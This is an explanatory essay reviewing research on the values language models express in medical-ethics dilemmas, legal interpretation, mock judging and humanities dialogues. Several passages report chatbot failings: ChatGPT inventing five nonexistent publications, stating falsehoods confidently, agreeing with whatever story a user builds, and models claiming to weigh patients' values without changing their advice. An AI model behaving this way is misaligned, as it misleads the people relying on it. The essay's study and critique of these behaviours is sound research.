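GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, for instance because the choice depended on medical evidence or the scenario seemed contrived. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. The choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care.

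In January 2026, the researchers gave every case to 12 models ten times at temperature 1. They told each model to act as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once.

The method for estimating priorities starts by tagging each option according to whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or leaves it unaffected (0). Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's shows which values are at stake in the choice. One case is about whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. In the example below, the tags for the hold come from the study, while the weights and the tags for discharge are invented.

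| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags for involuntary hold | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Tags for discharge | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Weight given to the value | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight × difference | −1.0 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The last row adds up to −0.4. The method treats this sum as the log-odds of choosing the hold, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. A sum of 0 would mean an even chance, and −0.4 means a 40% chance.

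In the actual study, the researchers know the tags and the choices but not the weights. They use logistic regression to find the four weights that best predict a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases. A model that keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever else is at stake, will get a high weight for autonomy.

The researchers turn the weights into shares by dividing each one by 0.262, taking the exponential, and dividing each result by the total of all four. The invented weights become 50% for autonomy, 23% for beneficence, 16% for nonmaleficence and 11% for justice. The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

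The physicians as a group gave autonomy a 43.7% share. Eight of the 12 models had profiles no further from the group's than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%.

These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on the tags. GPT-5.2 did the initial tagging, although physicians revised the tags in 18 cases. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, two of them gave the same tag only 59% of the time on average. Recalculating with the new tags changed the top value for six of the 12 models and left the full ranking of values unchanged for only two. The order of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.2 is further from this panel than Gemini 3 Pro more strongly than the claim that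 GPT-5.2 puts beneficence first.

The abstract of an earlier version, titled *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, described a method that "recovers value priorities directly from decisions". The current abstract says that the method "estimates" the priorities that models express, which fits the evidence better. Fifty varied dilemmas can reveal a tendency, which comes close to the third level of claim, but each is a written case with two options. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether anything inside the models represents these values and causes the choices.

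### One model and a panel of physicians

The models in this study rarely changed their answers to a case. For 11 of the 12, all ten answers were identical in more than half of the cases. The physicians were often divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers were also no more likely to vary on the cases that divided physicians most.

The comparison is between one model answering ten times and 25 physicians answering once each. Disagreement among the physicians doesn't show how firmly each one holds a view, and a physician asked ten times might be just as consistent as the model. The results therefore don't show that models hold their values more firmly than physicians do.

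A fairer comparison is between how much models differ from one another and how much physicians do. Chandak and colleagues found that the average difference between two profiles was 0.100 among models and 0.114 among physicians, a gap that could easily be chance. With 12 models and 25 physicians, this doesn't prove that the two groups are equally varied, but there's no sign that the models all share one outlook.

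Pooling the physicians can also make the group look more moderate than most of its members. When people with strong but opposite priorities answer the same case, their combined share moves towards 50%, which shrinks the estimated weights. Chandak and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring how far individual physicians, too, are from the group.

Giving the same answer to an identical question is weak evidence that a model holds a firm value. Its answer should also stay the same when the question changes in ways that don't matter, and change when the question changes in ways that do. The researchers tested both on three models. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of recommendations, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%.

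Chandak and colleagues call this a sharp response to values, but it also means that about three-quarters of recommendations stayed the same after the reversal. The other facts in a case may sometimes have outweighed the change, or the models may have defaulted to a familiar answer, as they did with the parents who had already agreed to a transfusion. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

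Some researchers would like a model's answers to reflect the spread of human opinion. If physicians split 55 to 45, the model would give one recommendation about 55% of the time and the other about 45%. The advice an individual patient received would then depend on chance, which few people would want from a physician. A model could instead explain that physicians disagree and ask what matters to the patient. The models in the study already did part of this, since their written answers usually discussed values on both sides before recommending one option.

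### When the patient states a preference

If reasonable physicians disagree, the patient's priorities should often decide the treatment. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models take those priorities into account. It used two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case had 13 versions, 12 with a statement such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" and one with no statement. Four models answered each version once, giving 104 answers, and rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to 5.

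Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its other figures. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 62.5% of the relevant comparisons. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering made its ratings slightly less responsive to them.

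Basu describes the gap between acknowledging values and changing the recommendation as a form of misalignment. Judging the models by the patient's wishes is reasonable, but the study has no measure of how much a recommendation should change. A patient with chest pain who prefers natural remedies may still need the same urgent tests. The models also produced the ratings themselves, and nobody checked whether a one-point change meant a real difference in treatment. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with clinicians as judges. For now, it shows that a model saying it has considered a patient's values is poor evidence that it has acted on them.

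### The case for auditing

These studies are worth continuing because patients and physicians already receive such answers. A patient who dislikes one physician's advice can seek a second opinion from someone with different priorities. But if a hospital or a popular app uses a single model, thousands of patients may get advice that leans the same way, even if models as a group are diverse. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about treatment were the strongest predictor of regional differences in US health spending. A model with a steady preference for intervention could therefore affect costs as well as care, although the researchers did not measure such effects.

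This argument doesn't depend on a model holding values in any deeper sense. If a model regularly steers patients towards aggressive treatment, that matters whether the cause is a value, a habit of phrasing or a quirk of training. But an audit has to test the model in the way people use it. These studies present a clearly described case and usually two options, while a patient may leave out many of the facts and not mention any options.

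Basu's study responds to a proposal for labels, similar to nutrition labels, that would disclose the values behind medical AI systems' recommendations. Such labels would need frequent updates. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. The share for autonomy rose from 6.1% to 12.0%, and the usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. GPT-5.2 had been outside the range that covered 95% of the physicians, while the newer model was just inside it.

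## What legal studies claim when a chatbot reads a text or decides a case

Legal researchers use chatbots in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some ask a chatbot what a word in a statute or contract means, and treat the reply as evidence of how ordinary people understand the word. The chatbot is then a synthetic participant, so researchers need to check its answers against those of real people. Others give a chatbot a whole case to decide, and then say what kind of judge it makes. These rulings are evidence about the chatbot itself, and researchers who collect them often describe something like a character.

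### The chatbot as an ordinary reader

American courts often have to decide whether a general word covers an unusual object or event. Many judges are textualists, who interpret a law according to what its text would convey to an ordinary reader. According to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), all the justices of the US Supreme Court follow some version of textualism when they interpret statutes.

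The ordinary meaning of a term is what an ordinary reader would take it to mean, and most textualists treat this as at least partly a question of fact. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested during a hearing that polling 100 ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. Judges rarely have a poll, so they rely on intuition, dictionaries and sometimes corpora, which are large searchable collections of text.

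The classic example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is obviously a vehicle, but people disagree about bicycles and skateboards. In 2020 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published a survey that asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether objects like these are vehicles. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the same question about 25 objects and compared its answers with the survey responses.

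Engel and McAdams wanted a distribution of replies because a single answer doesn't show how close the alternatives were. If a model gives "yes" a 51% chance and "no" a 49% chance, a judge who sees only the likelier answer won't know that the question was nearly even. So they asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, where the share of "yes" replies should roughly match the model's probability of "yes". They used that share as a proxy for how the general population understands the word. They avoided the more accurate GPT-4 because they feared it would hide plausible minority answers. Their 17 tasks took 42,500 requests and cost about $50.

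Inferring the population's probabilities from the model's is risky, and the first comparison with the survey was disappointing. With Tobia's own wording, GPT distinguished obvious cases from debatable ones, but it was much more confident than people that a wheelchair, a toy car and a drone are vehicles. Asking it to define "vehicle" first didn't help. Engel and McAdams then asked GPT to state its belief, first as a percentage and then on a graded scale, and the answers on the graded scale came closest to the survey.

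*Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that the researchers picked the prompt that best fitted Tobia's results, so the fit can't show that the prompt would work for another word. The Mayo Clinic team's revised ethics prompts had the same weakness. The post adds that even the best prompt matched the survey well for trucks and buses but poorly for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars, where a court is much more likely to need help.

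### Judge Newsom's concurrences

In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, became the best-known advocate of the method. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom couldn't find a clear criterion in dictionaries, so he and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts. The court decided the case on other grounds.

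Newsom tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon*, a criminal case about the federal sentencing guidelines. This time the phrase was "physically restrained", and the question was whether it covers someone kept in place by the threat of a gun. He compared several models' answers.

Judge Newsom's main argument, in *Snell*, was that models are trained on every kind of text, from novels to comment threads, and so can offer "useful statistical predictions" about how ordinary people use words. He was more cautious in *Deleon*, where he gave the models a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

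Scholarship and judicial opinion soon began to support each other. In a draft already accepted by a law review, Engel and McAdams had predicted that lawyers would start using chatbots this way. Newsom then wrote in *Snell* that language models can map how ordinary people use words. The Volokh Conspiracy post finds no data in the opinion to support this claim and concludes that its source, if it has one, seems to be Engel and McAdams's article. The published version of that article in turn cites *Snell*, including for the claim that the training data reflect everyday usage. Neither the article nor the opinion contains a measurement of how well the training data represent ordinary English.

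The critics have ties to the work they criticize. Tobia, whose survey served as the benchmark, co-wrote the critical article with Waldon and others, and they thank Newsom for his comments on it.

### The evidence against

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, divide the objections into two kinds. There is a "reliability gap" if small changes to the prompt or settings reverse the answer, and an "epistemic gap" if the answers are steady but don't measure what people understand by a word. The second is the problem of construct validity. They compare it to estimating the sun's temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. Such a survey could be large and repeatable without providing any information about the sun.

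Waldon and colleagues mostly criticise the argument from training data. They call several beliefs myths, including that training data reflect natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, and that a chatbot can accurately summarise its own training data. Post-training often relies on people's ratings, and raters may like a tidy definition even if it doesn't match how people talk.

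Using a word also differs from talking about it. To find out whether people call a trampoline "landscaping", a linguist would collect sentences in which people describe their gardens. Purushothama and colleagues think that a chatbot asked for a word's meaning probably imitates what people have written about the word in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions. If so, the chatbot Newsom queried may have given him a blend of the kind of definitions he had already found unhelpful.

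Purushothama and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers change with the wording of the question. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered in each of 138 short insurance disputes, using nine wordings of each question. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some offered options A and B, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With the simplest wording, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, which suggests that the facts did not affect their answers.

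That result makes GPT-4, the strongest model, look worse than it was. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. One of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that someone is *not* covered, and the researchers accept that people find such sentences hard too. The people in the comparison saw only one wording, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been with nine. Most of the models were also small or had received little post-training. The researchers chose them to test whether a huge amount of training text is enough by itself, and the results are good evidence that it isn't.

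The comparison with people is more damaging. More than 1,300 Americans had judged the same disputes in an earlier study, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4 came closest to them, but only with the simplest wording, and its probabilities still accounted for only 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". Even when the researchers chose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" that best fitted the human answers, GPT-4 disagreed with the majority in about one dispute in six. In one case, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

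Newer models may have solved part of the problem. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and others in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, gave fairly stable answers to reworded questions but still didn't match people's judgements well. A wrong answer can do more harm in court if it is stable, because a judge who repeats the question will get the same answer and trust it more.

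Harvard Law School has publicised a larger project by Carissa Chen, a graduate student inspired by Newsom's opinions. Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over time and when she added irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Chen argues that a person would probably give the same answer six months later. That is plausible for the tomato question, but less obviously true of the hard cases that reach an appeals court.

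### How defenders reply

Newsom agrees with his critics that a judge shouldn't ask a chatbot to settle the case. At a Harvard event about Chen's project, he distinguished between asking what "landscaping" means and asking whether this trampoline was landscaping. Joel Erickson, who helped design Chen's experiment, agreed that researchers should test the general questions too, but expected the same inconsistency. Waldon and colleagues tested the two questions Newsom asked and found that very slight changes in wording could produce opposite answers. They were looking for wordings that would do this, so their test shows that a judge could get the opposite answer but doesn't measure how often that would happen by accident.

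Frederick defends the models as prediction engines. She argues that a model trained on experiments about how people understand language could predict people's understanding well. That may be right, but such a model would differ from the public chatbots that she and Newsom consulted.

Engel and McAdams compare chatbots with dictionaries, which courts have cited for two centuries even though the public doesn't know which examples of usage an editor considered or which alternatives the editor rejected. They also think a court could use chatbots as a cheap first check and save surveys for cases that remain in doubt. Chen suggests that agreement among many models across many prompts may point to a real consensus about a word's meaning. But agreement among models is weak evidence of agreement among people, as the medical ethics study by Soffer and colleagues showed.

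The best reply compares chatbots with judges. In a study by Martínez that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from past American cases, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track public understanding at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in five far too high. Both could be right, since judges may be poor at guessing what ordinary people think. But a judge who consults GPT-4 needs to know which answers to ignore, and the model does not reliably indicate which ones.

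These findings are weak evidence about a chatbot's values. A model that classes a trampoline as landscaping has at most made a poor guess about English usage. Values become relevant when researchers ask the model to decide a case.

### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice given a language model an experiment that earlier researchers had designed for federal judges. The first time, described in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), they used an appeal based on a real case before the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

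Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had turned the case into an experiment with 31 US federal judges, and later repeated it with 91 students. They varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent saying that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while others received one saying that it was required, which supported reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude after the war shouldn't affect the legal question.

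Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge and ran each of the four versions 25 times at temperature 0.7. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so they had it summarise both first. They accept that 100 runs of one model are not comparable to 100 judges. The approximate percentages below are derived from the group differences they report.

| Share that upheld the conviction | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
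|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant. They gave the precedent little weight and even upheld more convictions when it favored reversal, though with only 31 judges that difference may be chance. The students ignored the defendant's character and followed the precedent. GPT-4o behaved more like the students, so Posner and Saran call it a "formalist". In legal theory, formalists hold that judges should apply only the legal rules. Legal realists believe that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own sympathies, and many of them think this is good.

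The experiment is better evidence of a tendency than a questionnaire would be, because the researchers changed one fact at a time and never asked GPT-4o what it valued. But the abstract's statement that the model "applies precedent correctly" is too strong, because GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three times out of four even when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so upholding the conviction wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a strict formalist would have reversed more often.

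The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and should influence it too, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them, and it also stopped responding to the precedent. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction, explaining that this served justice and accountability.

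The defendant's character mattered under only one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this prompt brought GPT-4o closer to the judges, but they also report that the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did.

They repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or temperatures, and in 12 of these runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The gap could still be large. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4.1 tended to go against the precedent and was unaffected by sympathy, while at 1.0 it followed the precedent and responded to sympathy. Because its behaviour changed with this setting, it is hard to attribute a judicial philosophy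 to the model as one might to a human judge.

Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest this is because these models could read the full documents, whereas the summaries for GPT-4o had probably removed the subtle cues. But they also say the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full.

### GPT-5 and a car accident

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran's second study, uses a more ordinary dispute. A woman is badly injured as a passenger in her friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she can recover all of it, but Kansas law caps the amount at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

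Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given this case to 61 federal judges in eight versions. Half were set in a Wyoming court, which must follow a clear rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were set in a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Lawyers call this kind of test a standard, because it leaves more to the judge's discretion. Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both friends lived as the correct answer under this standard. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic.

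GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The judges scored about as well as they would have by tossing a coin, but their decisions weren't random. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran think many of them found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so some probably also made plain mistakes, such as mixing up where the plaintiff lived.

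The gap between 100% and 52% arises partly because the judges, unlike GPT-5, were spread unevenly over the eight versions. If each version counts equally, the judges' score rises to 61%. The definition of a correct answer matters even more. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because it tells courts to weigh several factors, including where the injury happened. A judge who chose the state of the accident may have been using the discretion the law allowed. In the Wyoming versions, where the rule is clear, the judges were right about 77% of the time when each version counts equally, which reduces GPT-5's lead from 48 points to about 23.

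Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o 90%, Llama 4 Maverick 75% and GPT-4.1 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Its overall score alone doesn't distinguish this pattern from guessing.

Posner and Saran see a trend towards "error-free allegiance to formalism" in the most advanced models, but their two experiments support only the narrower claim that the newest models they tested applied a stated legal test very accurately in one well-documented dispute. The evidence for calling the human judges "realist" is no stronger, because they responded to sympathy in the war crimes case but not in the car accident case.

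### Whether a formalist is a better judge

Posner and Saran resist the conclusion that GPT-5 is a better judge than the humans were. In *Judge AI*, they argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to the students counts heavily against the model, because few people think that students would make better judges than experienced professionals. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a public lecture in April 2026, which the University of Chicago Law School summarised in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

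The comparison shows that following the rules isn't enough to make someone a good judge, but it doesn't establish Posner and Saran's claim that the idea of GPT as the superior judge is "decisively contradicted". Experience could make judges better at most of their work but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The students might be right about this case simply because they followed the law.

Their other argument is stronger. Legislators can't foresee every case, so a rule will sometimes produce a result that almost nobody wants. A judge can prevent that by departing from the rule, and such departures may help the law to develop and keep the public's trust. On this view, the judges who avoided the damages cap were doing part of their job, though a formalist would say they made a decision that belonged to the legislature. An experiment can measure how often judges depart from a rule, but it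 can't show which view is right.

GPT-5 matched the law as Klerman and Spamann defined it but not the practice of federal judges, which makes it hard to call an AI judge "aligned" or not. Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train models to follow the formal law or the law as courts apply it. A high score for legal accuracy can count for or against a model, depending on which standard is chosen.

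Posner and Saran also offer an explanation for the formalism. Judges rarely write that they felt sorry for someone, and none of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons. A model trained on judicial opinions and textbooks therefore learns an "official story" in which judges simply apply the law. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also write that their conclusion wouldn't apply to models trained with human feedback, although OpenAI had used such feedback to train GPT-4o. Post-training that rewards careful obedience to instructions could produce the same rulings even if the model had not learned the official story.

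### Law or justice, as instructed

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how instructions affect models' decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases set a legal rule against justice in the particular situation. People tended to balance the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

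This seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's failure to make GPT-4o rule like a realist. One possible reason is that "decide according to justice" is a much clearer instruction than "use a legal realist approach". The war crimes case may also have been a poor test. A realist who cares about the victims of atrocities could easily uphold even a remorseful defendant's conviction, so GPT-4o's unchanged ruling doesn't show that it ignored the instruction.

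If a few words can move a model from strict law to pure justice, "formalist" describes the model together with its instructions, not the model alone. Posner and Saran told both models that they were judges, and a model playing a judge may apply rules because judges do so in the texts it learned from. Their results would support a claim about the model's own character only if the formalism persisted across roles and instructions, and Katz and Zamir's results suggest that it doesn't.

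The models in Katz and Zamir's study may still have a stable tendency to carry out one instruction thoroughly, though this is closer to obedience than to a view about law and justice. They were consistently one-sided, whichever side the researchers chose, and their decisions varied much less than people's did. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. Human judges also take instructions, from statutes and higher courts, but most of them still care about fairness when told to apply a rule.

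This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the instructions. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes. If the models behind such platforms respond as Katz and Zamir's did, one sentence in a system prompt could determine whether thousands of people have their disputes settled by the wording of their contracts or by the model's standard of fairness, and they might never see that sentence.

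## Conversations with chatbots in the humanities

Humanities scholars tend to talk with a chatbot at length rather than ask it to choose between two options. They publish all or part of the conversation with their own commentary. Such a transcript can be evidence about the chatbot, the texts it learned from, or the person who asked the questions, and many authors don't say which they mean.

### An interview in a philosophy magazine

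In March 2023, Rick Lewis of the magazine *Philosophy Now* put 13 questions to ChatGPT. He printed the first five exchanges in an editorial and published the whole conversation online, unedited, as *Interview with a Chatbot* (2023). He wanted to give readers a better idea of what chatbots could and couldn't do, and drew no further conclusion.

Lewis asked some trick questions, such as whether the current King of France has a beard, a famous puzzle involving statements about things that don't exist. ChatGPT pointed out that France is a republic. It also correctly named the winner of the 1959 FA Cup final. In the same confident tone, it said that flying is more energy-efficient than sailing and that a 50-to-60-year trip to Barnard's Star is possible with current technology.

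ChatGPT wrote that it had no personal opinions on the trolley problem or on whether an AI can be conscious, and summarised what other people think. But it also wrote that it had no desire to take over the world and that it followed ethical guidelines. When Lewis asked who had written the guidelines, it credited a team of researchers, engineers and ethicists at OpenAI, and listed safety, transparency, fairness and reliability as their principles.

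### Three readings of a transcript

A reader can take the answers about world domination and ethical guidelines in at least three ways.

| Reading | What the answers would show | Claim about the model's values? |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony from the model | ChatGPT has no wish for power and follows ethical rules | Yes |
| Document of the culture that trained it | How people, including OpenAI's staff, wrote about AI and wanted it to sound in early 2023 | Not by itself |
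| Prompt for the author's own thinking | A question worth pursuing, such as who should write a chatbot's rules | No |

Treating the chatbot's answers as testimony needs the most support, because the reader has to assume that the model can detect its own desires and report them accurately. The Barnard's Star answer shows how easily ChatGPT produced fluent but false statements. After post-training, it would probably have denied having plans for world domination whether or not that was true.

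Reading the transcript as a cultural document requires fewer assumptions than reading it as evidence of the model's own values. The culture it reflects includes the writing on which OpenAI trained the model and the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and readers can't separate the two from a transcript. An author who says that the model itself favours the views it repeats is making a claim about its values.

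A transcript that only prompts the author's thinking doesn't have to be accurate or typical, because readers can judge the resulting idea on its merits, just as they could if a remark overheard on a bus had prompted it.

### Dialogues about religion

On 12 July 2023 the theologian Davor Džalto asked ChatGPT whether Orthodox Christianity is compatible with anarchism. He published the exchange, edited for length and clarity, as *Orthodoxy, Anarchism And AI*. ChatGPT first said that the Trinity has no hierarchy and that this is close to anarchist ideas. Džalto objected that Orthodox theology stresses the "monarchy of the Father", the idea that the Father is the source of the other two persons. ChatGPT agreed at once and explained why this needn't conflict with anarchism either.

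Džalto found the next answer too general to be very useful and suggested looking at the etymology. ChatGPT analysed "monarchy" and then, after he corrected it, "anarchy", which it traced to the absence of a ruler. The Greek root can also mean "beginning" or "origin", which is probably the connection he wanted, since they were discussing the Father as the origin of the Trinity. He told ChatGPT that it had nothing meaningful to offer on the issue. When he asked for publications, it listed five that don't exist. The printed version describes the list but doesn't reproduce it.

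ChatGPT adjusted its account after each objection, so the transcript is poor evidence of any settled view. A reader who takes its answers as a report of its views might still conclude that it considers Orthodoxy and anarchism reconcilable. Džalto himself assesses the quality of its theology, which readers can judge from the answers he printed.

Simona Hendrychová, who studies religions at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, wrote *Evolution in Conversation* (2023) "with" ChatGPT rather than about it. They discussed science, politics and public trust. She brought up degrowth, the view that societies should put well-being ahead of economic growth, and asked what it could contribute to seven topics, from research ethics to the digital divide. ChatGPT named a benefit for each and no drawbacks.

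Hendrychová concluded from ChatGPT's apparent endorsement of degrowth that it affirms whatever story the user is building, and she compared the result to an enormous echo chamber. She could have tested this simply by asking for the case against degrowth, but she didn't. Still, her question invited ChatGPT to give benefits, so the reply gives little reason to think that it favours degrowth.

### The chatbot as a second voice

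In a duoethnography, two people compare their experiences of the same thing and question each other's interpretations. Some researchers now replace one of the two people with a chatbot. *AI-Human Duoethnography for Educational Leadership* acknowledges that the method normally compares two human lives, but it uses an AI system, which it calls a "structured interlocutor", to help a middle-level manager in education reflect on the job. The study mostly treats the transcript as a prompt for thinking, so the manager's reflections could be valuable even if the chatbot's replies were all clichés.

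But the chatbot has no work experience of its own to compare with the manager's. It may also be a weak critic if, as Hendrychová found, it goes along with whatever the user says. The conversation could then seem to include two perspectives while containing little more than the manager's own.

Du Preez and Visser (2026), in *Intra-Acting with ChatGPT*, use "we" for themselves and the chatbot together. They had ChatGPT write an imaginary scene about sustainability, ethics and the curriculum, then traced how these concepts developed. Their theory locates meaning in relations rather than in separate individuals, so their "we" doesn't commit them to saying that ChatGPT cares about sustainability, but a reader who doesn't know the theory could easily take it that way.

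Some authors do make claims about a chatbot's values. *Exploring the Synergy Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* uses conversations with ChatGPT to examine a neurodivergent academic's experience of leadership. It reports that the replies about hypervigilance revealed connections the academic hadn't noticed, which a dialogue can reasonably show. But it also says the study demonstrates that AI can be a "sensitive and ethical collaborator". Helpful replies to one person can't establish that a chatbot is ethical, just as the ratings in the vitamin D study couldn't establish that one is empathetic.

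Researchers can discuss their use of a chatbot without making it a participant. In *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Utilizing ChatGPT Through an I-Thou Framework*, Dong and Younker (2025) also wrote a dialogue. It is about editing a doctoral dissertation with ChatGPT, and its two speakers are the student and the supervisor.

### Questions about a field's own concepts

Specialists can also question a chatbot about concepts in their own field, where they can more easily spot mistakes and patterns in its answers. Dirk Spennemann, who works on cultural heritage at Charles Sturt University in Australia, did this in *ChatGPT and the Generation of Digitally Born "Knowledge"* (2023). In this field, "values" are the reasons for preserving a place, such as its historical, aesthetic or social importance. Spennemann had ChatGPT write about these values and examined the essays' length, reading level and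 references. One book, Laurajane Smith's *Uses of Heritage*, accounted for 25 of the citations.

That count can show which works ChatGPT associates with the subject, but not that ChatGPT wants to preserve anything. A hurried reader could infer such a wish from a title about how a model "interprets cultural heritage values". In *Exhibiting the Heritage of COVID-19* (2023), Spennemann asked ChatGPT to design an exhibition about the pandemic and suggest sites connected with it. He chose the subject because specialists had written little about it, which makes it a better test of whether ChatGPT can do more than repeat a well-known literature.

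Carol Bacchi developed a method of policy analysis called "What's the Problem Represented to be?", which examines how a proposed solution defines the problem it is meant to solve. In June 2023 she asked ChatGPT what kind of problem current policy represents childhood obesity to be. The reply listed healthy eating, exercise, better school food and public awareness. When she raised poverty and fast-food advertising, ChatGPT described both as closely linked to obesity. She also raised the redistribution of wealth, which ChatGPT described as an atypical policy response that could help indirectly.

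Bacchi printed these replies and concluded that ChatGPT's answers tended to be liberal or neoliberal, disagreeing with researchers who had called it left-leaning. But she had asked how current policy represents the problem. If policy concentrates on diet and exercise, ChatGPT may simply have described it correctly. Her other example also fits the label poorly, because the first reply about Aboriginal deaths in custody mentioned systemic racism.

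She also concluded that the answers closely follow the wording of the question, and her follow-ups support this better than they support her political conclusion. The effect of wording weakens the political conclusion, because an outlook that changes with the question comes partly from the person asking.

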